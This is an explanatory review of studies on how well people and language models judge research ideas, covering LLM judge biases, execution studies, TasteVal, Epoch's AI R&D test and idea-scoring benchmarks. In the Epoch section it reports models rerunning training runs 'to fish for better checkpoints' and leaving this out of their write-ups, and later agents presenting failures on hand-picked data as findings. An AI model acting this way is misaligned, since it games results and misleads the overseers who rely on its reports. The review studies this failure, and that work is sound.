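Gottweis and colleagues checked 2,000 of Co-Scientist's matches for order effects. With simple instructions to compare the two hypotheses, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the second one, while the debate format almost eliminated this bias. Such a bias could distort a whole tournament if, for example, a program always listed the new idea second and so gave every new idea an unfair advantage.

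In TASTE, models estimated the probability that one of two proposals was better. Reversing the order of the proposals changed this estimate by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4 for Fable 5. Much of Qwen's change is ordinary inconsistency, since its estimates also moved by 16 points when the same pair was repeated in the same order.

Averaging a model's results over both orders of presenting two proposals removes a constant position bias, but only reduces random inconsistency. For example, if a model's unbiased preference for a proposal is 55%, but it adds 10 points to whichever proposal comes first, its results will be 65% and 45%, which average to 55%. TASTE uses these averages, yet the models whose results changed most with the order still tended to score worse (correlation −0.46).

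The models also sometimes judged proposals by how well they answered the accompanying question, although the instructions told judges to focus on the quality of the ideas instead. When two proposals answered the same question, five leading models based their choice mainly on this fit in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the questions differed, according to an LLM that classified their explanations.

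Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of pairs with different questions, but on only 31% of pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised the five models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though with only 18 such pairs, this is about three more correct answers per model. It is plausible that seeing the question lowers accuracy, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions and answer what the user asked. This effect matters in practice because someone who asks for ideas on a problem will usually be comparing several answers to the same question.

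### Better designs, but not better questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had models write ideas for others to judge, whereas in TASTE the models do the judging. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a leading political scientist and Hall's former adviser. Nineteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics, and more than 260 of these were usable.

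AI models and PhD candidates in American politics judged pairs of proposals. In each pair, one proposal came from a model and the other was a condensed version of a published Snyder paper, and the judges didn't know which was which. Hall and Myers picked human judges who weren't very familiar with Snyder's work. The judges chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach more about an important question if nobody yet knew the answers.

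On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time. Older models tended to suggest crude comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that hadn't, even though the two groups may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost all the new models won more than half of their matchups with the papers. They looked for natural experiments, where chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives a win rate of 93% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On the Elo scale, going from 9% to 93% against the same opponent is a gain of about 850 points.

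This is a big improvement, but the comparison favours the models in some ways. Snyder published many of the papers decades ago. He also had to use data that existed and report how each study turned out, whereas a proposal can describe an ideal natural experiment without anyone checking that the records are available or that the rule worked as described.

The models did much worse on the choice of question. According to 杨, only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's papers, and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons. Models show a similar strength in design in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best expert attempts with less than half the computing. But because the problems were supplied, this test doesn't measure whether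 a model can find a good question.

The SnyderBench result on questions is hard to interpret because the human judges did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If all the judges had chosen at random, every model would have won about half the time, so a win rate near 50% could mean either that a model's questions are as good as Snyder's or that the judges couldn't tell. A rate well below 50% needs another explanation, such as a general preference for Snyder's topics or a consistent preference among the AI judges.

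Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be a meaningful concept, or that people may value a question partly because a human asked it. The second explanation doesn't fit their test very well, since the judges didn't know who had written each question. To test whether some questions really are better, researchers could have several experts judge the same pairs, let them discuss their choices, and see whether agreement rises as it did among the confident researchers in TASTE.

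## The view that only carrying out an idea shows its worth

A reviewer who gives a proposal 7 out of 10 for expected effectiveness is predicting how an experiment will turn out, but usually nobody runs the experiment, so the reviewer never learns whether the prediction was right. Weather forecasters improve partly because they find out the next day whether it rained. People who think ideas must be carried out to show their worth argue that ratings of research ideas deserve trust only after they have been checked against results in the same way. Adding reviewers or giving them longer to discuss a proposal might make their ratings more consistent but no more accurate.

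Nobody can carry out thousands of ideas, so a more modest version of this view is that quick ratings can be used to sort them, as long as someone carries out a sample and reports how well the ratings predicted the outcomes.

### Forty-three ideas, before and after the work

The main evidence comes from the 2025 execution study by Si and colleagues. It used ideas from the 2024 rating study, in which blind reviewers had found AI ideas more novel than human ones. The 43 researchers who took part named their preferred topics, and the team gave each of them a random idea on one of those topics without saying whether a person or an AI had written it. Random assignment kept the researchers from picking the ideas that looked most promising. Of the 43, 24 carried out AI ideas and 19 human ideas.

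The researchers had three months, and earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing. They ran the experiments, wrote a four-page paper and handed over their code. Human ideas took them 112.6 hours on average, and AI ideas 93.7. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from either, wrote 181 reviews and spent 52.5 minutes on each. Four of their scores matched ones from 2024, so the team could compare the same ideas before and after the work:

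| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. The best-supported result is that the AI ideas' scores fell further, by 1.0 to 1.8 points depending on the measure. These four differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Stricter reviewers in the second round probably don't explain them either, because they would have lowered both groups' scores.

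The AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but it is less certain that they ended up worse than the human ideas. If every review counts as a separate piece of data, the human ideas' final scores are significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though not for novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, since one failed experiment lowers all of them. When each idea counts only once, none of the differences in final scores is significant.

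Both groups scored poorly, with average overall scores of 3.4 and 4.0. On the review form, a 3 means a clear rejection from a major AI conference, and a 4 means "Ok but not good enough". Several researchers still developed their projects into submissions later.

### Why the AI ideas fell further

One possible cause is that the researchers changed the ideas. The team allowed changes to the experiments but not to the core method, and checked every request. Human ideas needed 2.9 changes on average and AI ideas 3.1, mostly to datasets, models and the wording of prompts; one AI idea, for example, called for a dataset that doesn't exist.

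The most important change was that Si and colleagues replaced human judges with automatic scoring in six AI ideas, because hiring people to judge a model's output would have cost too much. No human ideas were changed this way. One of the six was about adapting a model's answers to different cultures. A reviewer of the proposal had praised its plan to consult native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six ideas and found almost the same gap.

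Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall either. The people who carried out AI ideas spent 19 fewer hours on them, which could mean less effort or simpler projects. But reviewers gave the two groups nearly equal scores for following the original proposal (6.5 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas) and identical scores for code quality. Dropouts are harder to rule out as an explanation. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. If people were more likely to leave when a project was going badly, the finished projects are better than a random sample would be.

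Carrying out the ideas changed the evidence reviewers had. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. For example, one AI idea was to reduce a model's social biases by having it reason through analogies. A reviewer wrote that this would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was "pretty hard to predict". The finished project got an average overall score of 4.0. After execution, almost every set of reviews discussed how well the method had performed. A reviewer of another AI idea, a method for making chatbots more empathetic, noted that it did little better than simply asking the model for empathy.

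Reviewers of the finished experiments also noticed problems that reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements. Some of these are faults of the idea, but a missing comparison may be the fault of the person who carried it out.

### How well the early ratings predicted the late ones

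Someone choosing between ideas mainly needs the highest-rated proposals to become the best projects. Here, the correlation between the overall scores for proposals and for finished projects was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement scores, the correlations were −0.32 and 0.21. Taken at face value, these figures mean that picking the highest-rated proposals would have been no better than picking at random.

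With so few ideas, though, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.4. Disagreement among reviewers also hides part of any real connection. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between ideas, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after).

If both reliabilities were 0.5, even a perfect connection would appear as a correlation of 0.5. The study therefore rules out a strong connection between these scores, but how promising an idea is could still be moderately connected to how well it turns out.

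The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about what current models propose. The results about reviewers will probably hold up better, because specialists still have to guess how experiments will turn out. The newer studies below use a different design, giving models a problem that people have chosen and measuring what the models do with it.

### Forecasting which method will win

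Researchers can also use past results to train a forecaster. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The forecaster reads a description of each method, with the results left out, and predicts which one did better on more benchmarks. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. Every test pair included at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

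| Forecaster | Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with the search tool but no training | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The 25 experts were researchers in natural language processing, and most had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction and did no better than random guessing. The system got seven more of the 45 pairs right than they did, which could be due to chance. However, the scoring was stricter for the system, because it had to be right with the methods in both orders, while the experts saw each pair only once. The same rule applied to the untrained GPT-4.1, so its 51.9% may reflect some skill.

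The larger concern is that the system may have learned superficial clues. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods and found little effect. They also had a language model suggest features that might distinguish the methods the system picked, such as a focus on a specialised task, and tested 289 of them. The system was right 81.3% of the time when such a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. It seems to rely partly on these clues, but it still gets most pairs right when they point to the wrong method.

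Published papers are also an unusual sample, since methods that fail often don't get published. The 33 unpublished pairs avoid this problem. Each consists of an idea from the execution study and the existing method it was meant to beat. The system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. This result is encouraging but not enough to justify discarding ideas based on the system's predictions.

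More records of real experiments may improve models' predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used over 2,600 records from nine areas of AI development, representing more than 171,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Giving models knowledge drawn from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results of new experiments in the same area by 0.27. When the models used these predictions to choose which experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger. With knowledge from other areas, the increase was 11.6%.

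### Choosing experiments for a given problem

In TasteVal, Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe keep the quality of execution the same by having one coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, run all the experiments. The person or model under test only describes each experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. The eight tasks are in AI development and include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor or 120 hours in total.

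The team recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing hours the expert needed to reach a score / computing hours the model needed to reach it

The score used is the lower of the two final scores, and the attempt that finished with it counts as having used all 40 hours. If the expert finishes with 80 points and the model passes 80 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with 60 points and the expert passes 60 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

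Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The interval is wide because results varied enormously between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

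TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn also count as part of research taste. Each task supplies a question worth answering and a score that measures progress, whereas a researcher deciding between proposals has neither. When the team hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt the tasks with the scoring method hidden, so the models may not have done worse relative to them.

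The tasks don't seem to require much invention either. A language model classified 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods. It found no component new to the literature in any of them, or in the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined existing methods without changing them. A high multiplier therefore shows skill at quickly finding a good combination of existing methods, which is valuable but different from having an original idea.

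TasteVal also tests forecasting directly by giving models the earlier experiments in an attempt and having them predict the score of the next one. The simplest guess is that the score won't change, while random variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best models' accuracy is about halfway between that of the simplest guess and this limit. They can therefore skip some experiments whose results they can predict, but still have to run many others.

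### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Models do much worse when they have to come up with the central idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which the language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

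Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 found no useful improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left its own out entirely. Anyone who relies on an agent to test an idea therefore has to check how the agent got its result.

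Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a less structured test. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was trained on. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use, plus further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on a conference scale from 1 to 6, and the grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

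The agents handled the engineering well. Of 11 collaborators who made forecasts beforehand, nine expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve, but the agents fixed every error except one bug in the software that ran them. They also proposed hypotheses similar to the original authors', but tested them poorly. They gave up promising hypotheses after small experiments, often on made-up or hand-picked data, and then presented the failures as findings. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

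The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments. Their built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an evaluation of agents that do research from idea to paper, warns against relying on that tool alone.

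These rejections are limited evidence because there were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had answered the same questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures.

Opus 4.8 failed both of these projects but had a compute multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, close to that of the best experts, so the use of older models doesn't fully explain the contrast with TasteVal. A more likely explanation is that in TasteVal a model gets feedback after every experiment on whether it is doing better. In an open-ended project, the model has to decide what would count as good evidence and when a negative result is convincing.

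### The limits of execution as a test

The most obvious objection is cost. At the rates in the execution study, wages and reviews came to about $2,850 per idea, excluding computing. Trying the 200 distinct ideas that an AI system produced on one topic would cost about $570,000. Checking ratings on only a sample would also be expensive, since measuring the correlation between early and late scores to within 0.1 would take about 385 ideas, or $1.1 million. These were short projects that needed little hardware, and a clinical trial or a new telescope would cost far more.

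Coding agents could reduce the cost of carrying out ideas, but then the result depends on the agent. In Epoch's test, Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the human training method in its training data, tried to implement the method, got several negative results and gave up. The method works, so someone relying on that attempt would have rejected a good idea.

A single failure is still informative. Suppose that 20% of ideas work, that one attempt at a working idea succeeds 70% of the time, and that an idea that doesn't work appears to succeed 10% of the time. After a failed attempt, the chance that the idea works drops from 20% to about 8%. After a successful one, it rises to about 64%, so more than a third of the apparent successes would be false.

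Research ideas also change during the work. Li and Chen argue in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one its authors started with, because each result leads them to revise part of it. The execution study didn't allow changes to the core method. This was necessary for a fair comparison, but the study may have undervalued ideas that a researcher would normally have fixed after the first disappointing result.

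Li and Chen also compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases. Some of those rewrites might have been better, but the judge could not know which version had already held up in an experiment.

Judging ideas by carrying them out also favours those whose success can be measured quickly. Wen and colleagues count how many benchmarks a method wins, so a method that narrowly wins two of three benchmarks ranks above one that wins the third by a wide margin. TasteVal's tasks run on a single processor, and scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes. A new theory might need years of work before it predicts anything better than the old one. For many questions, including some raised by the AI safety proposals in TASTE, researchers don't agree on what a successful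 result would look like.

Even when an experiment gives a clear result, someone has to judge whether it matters. One human idea in the execution study was to make a language model behave as if dangerous information had been removed from it. Other copies of the model intercept questions about the forbidden subject and give an evasive or random answer. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On a test of general knowledge, it fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. By these measures the idea worked very well, but reviewers gave it an average overall score of 5.3, just short of what a major conference would accept. One reader might see a cheap and effective safeguard, while another might object that the model still contains the dangerous information. More experiments could show how easily an attacker gets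 past the filter, but not how much the field should value a method that hides information without removing it.

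## Can language models replace the expert judge?

Having five experts review each of 200 ideas would cost $25,000 at the rates in the 2024 rating study. GPT-5.5 could score all 200 once for about $7, based on costs that Xin and colleagues report. Every system that sorts thousands of ideas therefore relies on an automated judge.

These judges come in three kinds. A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose model with written instructions, such as to list an idea's strengths and weaknesses, then give it an overall score from 1 to 10. A *judge with literature search* looks up related papers first. For example, the Idea Novelty Checker by Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*) collects a broad set of papers and then re-ranks them. A *trained reward model*, like the one by Bao and colleagues, is usually smaller and learns from thousands of labelled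 pairs.

In TASTE, the test on AI safety proposals, 19 prompted models agreed with researchers only 52% of the time, but it had just 92 pairs. Larger tests now cover all three kinds of judge.

### IdeaReward and 23 other judges

Xin and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,056 test items. Each idea is on a card with a title, a question, a motivation, a method and an experiment plan. Most cards come from real papers. The language model GLM-5.2 extracted the idea, rewrote it as a plan for future work, and removed the results and any names the authors had coined. The correct answers come from three sources:

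- *Reviews* (1,865 items). An accepted and a rejected submission come from the same machine learning conference and research area, and their average review scores differ by at least 0.5 points.
- *Citations* (1,091 items). Two papers on very similar topics came out within three months of each other, and one has collected citations at least twice as fast.
- *Direct annotation* (100 items). Two AI researchers chose the better of two ideas. In half of the pairs one idea came from a human and the other from an AI, and in the rest both came from AIs.

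Most items are pairs, but 549 are sets of four ideas to rank. The team also trained its own reward model, IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs from older papers and synthetic examples. These are some of the pairwise accuracies, in percent:

| Judge | Kind | Reviews | Citations | Human vs AI | AI vs AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaReward (Qwen version) | trained on reviews, citations and synthetic pairs | 67.8 | 72.4 | 98 | 94 |
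| Qwen3.8-27B | prompted | 62.8 | 57.6 | 81 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | prompted | 58.0 | 58.8 | 79 | 82 |
| ARIS | with literature search | 50.7 | 45.0 | 50 | 63 |
| Judge by Tong and colleagues | trained on citations | 51.6 | 60.6 | 20 | 52 |
| Skywork | general-purpose reward model | 50.4 | 47.3 | 21 | 71 |

None of the 23 existing judges scored above 62.8% on reviews or 60.6% on citations. IdeaReward beat them all on every measure, although it has only 8 billion parameters. Part of its advantage is that it was trained on labels made in nearly the same way as the test's, while most of the others were not. That is a fair way to build a judge for machine learning conferences, but it doesn't show whether IdeaReward would work in another field.

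People may still be much better judges than language models. The team had two annotators rank cards from the same pool, and their choices matched the papers' outcomes in 88% of 50 review pairs and 84% of 50 citation pairs. This is surprising because experts in most of the earlier studies agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion, which helps accuracy, and as AI researchers they may have recognised some of the published papers behind the cards. But if the figures are right, two people working together would beat IdeaReward by about 20 percentage points on reviews and 12 on citations.

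### Why the citation-trained judge did so badly

Tong and colleagues reported that their judge scored 88.5% on pairs of ICLR submissions and 82.7% on citations, far above the 51.6% and 60.6% it scored here.

Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Xin and colleagues don't state which version they used, but even the weakest version that Tong and colleagues trained scored 68.9% on the ICLR pairs. The scoring doesn't explain it either, since Tong and colleagues gave credit only if the judge was right in both orders of a pair.

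The gap between the ideas explains much of the difference in accuracy on reviews. The ICLR pairs were typically 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. Suppose a judge sees the difference in review score plus random error that follows a bell curve. A judge that is right 88.5% of the time at a gap of 6.1 points would then be right about 65% of the time at 2 points, 58% at 1 point and 54% at 0.5 points. Since 0.5 is the smallest gap Xin and colleagues allowed, their figure should be somewhat above 54%, so something else probably lowered it to 51.6%.

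The two teams used almost the same rules to choose pairs for comparing citations. Both required the winner to have at least twice as many citations as the loser (Xin and colleagues adjusted for the papers' ages), and both excluded pairs in which neither paper had many. Easier pairs are therefore unlikely to account for a fall of 22 points. Closer matching by topic could account for some of it, because a judge can't succeed by picking the more popular topic when both papers have the same one. However, Tong and colleagues found that citation training still helped on a set of closely matched pairs.

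Input format is probably the largest remaining factor. The judge learned from real titles and abstracts, which highlight results and often name a product or a model. Xin and colleagues gave it anonymous plans, all with the same date, and added an instruction to assess novelty, feasibility, significance and clarity. A judge that relies on impressive results and famous names would lose most of its evidence. Showing it the same pairs in both formats would test this. Until someone does, its high scores on abstracts are a poor reason to trust it on proposals, though some researchers already use it to judge them.

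### Bias towards AI-written ideas

On the 50 pairs that matched a human idea with an AI idea, the citation-trained judge agreed with the annotators only 20% of the time. All eight general-purpose reward models also scored below 50%, with the worst at 8%. Xin and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias towards text from language models. General-purpose reward models learn from people's preferences between chatbot answers, so they would plausibly prefer proposals that read like those answers. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 also wrote the cards for the human ideas. The large prompted models didn't share the bias and scored between 67% and 81%.

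IdeaReward's two versions scored 98% and 100%, but they may simply have learned to recognise human ideas, because the training data include 826 pairs in which the human idea counted as better by default. Human ideas are also easier to recognise on the cards because they had already been carried out. One human card in the benchmark plans to train on a particular dataset but leave out part of it "due to spurious correlations". The researchers presumably learned about that problem from doing the work or from others who had. The competing AI card names two standard datasets without any such detail.

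Xin and colleagues tried judging ideas by card length and by the number of datasets or baselines mentioned. The best of these rules scored 69% on the annotated pairs, so none of them explains IdeaReward's score. They also built 60 pairs in which the AI idea was better, using human ideas from rejected or uncited papers. A judge that always preferred the human idea would score zero on these pairs, but the two versions of IdeaReward scored 71.6% and 76.7%.

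So IdeaReward does respond to quality, but authorship probably still influences it. The Qwen version scores 94% when both ideas come from AIs and 77% when the human idea is the worse one, though the 60 pairs in the second group may have been harder. The 94% is the relevant figure for someone choosing among AI-generated ideas, and the prompted Qwen3.8-27B did almost as well on those pairs (91%). Many of them were easy, because the six models that wrote the ideas ranged from an old 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.5.

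### Recognising old ideas

A simple way to test a novelty judge is to give it ideas that have already been published. Xin and colleagues made idea cards from 50 papers that came out between January and October 2025, then asked four systems how novel the ideas were. The systems rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as novel, defined as a score of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. InnoEval and ARIS could search the web without restrictions that would hide the original papers, but found them for only 14% and 48% of the ideas. Intern-Atlas, which searches a database of papers, found the original for 80% and still rated every idea as novel. This may be partly because Intern-Atlas tends to give high scores, but a score that stays high after the system has found the original paper is useless for judging novelty.

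*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) examined how much language models' verdicts on novelty depend on their instructions. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted as judges. The team took highly rated ICLR 2026 papers whose reviewers had mostly praised their originality and never disputed it, and paired them with either low-rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed or ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from only a research area.

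One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with an AI idea, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Ties counted as errors, and some judges often declared ties, so part of the drop may be indecision. Mentioning reviewers may help because it leads the model to consider which idea looks like a successful conference paper, though the study doesn't test this.

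The accuracy figures assume that the AI ideas really were less novel. To check this, the team asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were AI-generated, including 25 chosen because Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had got them wrong. The professor preferred the human idea every time and considered none of the AI ideas novel. This is one person's opinion, but the instability is a problem even if the professor is wrong, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. The professor's verdict also doesn't contradict the 2024 study, in which selected AI ideas got higher novelty ratings than typical human ones.

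Judges did better when they considered one idea at a time and decided whether it was novel enough for a leading AI conference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9 out of 100 on a measure that weights novel and unoriginal ideas equally, and 92.5 when the team removed the definition of novelty from its instructions. Removing the definition lowered GPT-5.4's score from 70.5 to 64.6. A good novelty judge may therefore already exist, but one can't tell which model and instructions will work without testing them on similar ideas. In particular, results on human papers aren't a reliable guide. Leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points when both ideas came from people.

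This also affects claims that one idea generator is more original than another. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the instructions flipped between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points.

Searching the literature brought small and inconsistent gains in accuracy. Giving a judge five related abstracts raised its accuracy by at most 16 points, and for most judges much less. One judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after seeing separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Another had recognised an idea as a mixture of known parts, but reversed its verdict because none of the five abstracts contained the whole mixture. A system that let GPT-5.6 Sol search the web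 without limit scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and cost ten times as much. The Idea Novelty Checker and another purpose-built system scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest prompted judge.

A finer rating scale makes the task harder for language models. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six prompted models on 1,381 ideas that had human novelty scores from 1 to 5. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4, and they rarely identified the least or most novel ideas correctly.

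### Spotting a flawed plan

A judge could also save a laboratory money by noticing that an experiment can't test its own hypothesis, for example because it uses the wrong comparison or lets test data leak into training. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, with the results removed. The papers' reviewers had scored 458 low for soundness and 641 high. Twelve models judged each proposal under two sets of instructions. The standard instructions were to give a structured assessment, and the strict ones were to assume low soundness unless the proposal was clearly strong.

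| Judge and instructions | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% |

Ho and colleagues call the high approval rate under standard instructions an optimism bias. Strict instructions mainly make the models approve fewer proposals, and don't make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the average model would be right 58.9% of the time with the standard instructions and 58.2% with the strict ones.

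The reviewers had read the full papers, so some of the faults they noticed may not be visible in a proposal. To check this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given, one researcher per proposal. Under standard instructions, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound.

Xin and colleagues found a similar weakness. On 50 pairs that differed in what they call feasibility, all but one of the existing judges they tested did especially poorly, while IdeaReward did well. Their feasibility labels came from reviewers' scores for soundness or technical quality. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to recognise what reviewers consider solid work, but not whether a judge can tell if a particular laboratory has the time, money and skills to carry out a plan.

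### Learning from journal decisions

The strongest evidence that a model can beat experts comes from Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced recent journal articles to short pitches with a research question and its theoretical framing, but no methods or results. The task was to guess which of four tiers of prestige the journal belonged to. They trained small models on several thousand older pitches in each of eight social sciences, at a cost of about $10 per field for one of the models. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also judged the pitches:

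| Judge of 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 prompted models, average | 31.1% |
| One expert, average | 36.2% |
| Majority of experts, ties left out | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The best trained models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, but the task suits a trained model better than an expert. The models were trained on thousands of labelled examples and could learn where the researchers had drawn the lines between tiers, whereas the experts had to guess. Agreement between experts on the exact tier barely exceeded chance (0.047 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though they agreed moderately on the order of the pitches (0.307). Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings, too few for a reliable majority.

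The prompted models' results support this explanation. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier. But when Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches was better, three prompted models chose the one from the higher-tier journal 74% to 79% of the time. A trained version of GPT-4.1 did so 84.3% of the time, up from 76.0% before training. Much of the apparent gap between trained and prompted models therefore comes from how well they place the boundaries between tiers. The experts didn't take this version of the test, so nobody knows whether the trained model would still beat them.

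Gong and colleagues treat journal tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not as a measure of true quality. Models could also learn which topics each journal favours. The team argues that the models did not rely on such simple clues, because untrained models scored close to chance, but a model may need examples to learn those clues. When the team shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a smaller model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model seems to have depended much more on how the pitches were written.

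Prompted models can also predict, to some extent, where finished papers will be published. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that a one standard deviation increase in a model's overall score was associated with a finance paper being 44% more likely to appear in one of the three top journals within two years. Only 6.5% of the papers did so, so this is an increase of 2.9 percentage points, and most papers with high scores still didn't get in. Finished papers also contain results and proofs that a judge can check, which proposals don't.

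### Rejecting weak ideas and choosing good ones

Automated judges seem more useful for discarding bad ideas than for choosing between good ones. In the sets of four papers that Xin and colleagues took from conference reviews, most existing judges clearly separated the worst rejected papers from the other rejected ones, but not the good papers from the very good. IdeaReward picked the best of the four about 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the best existing judge and 25% for guessing.

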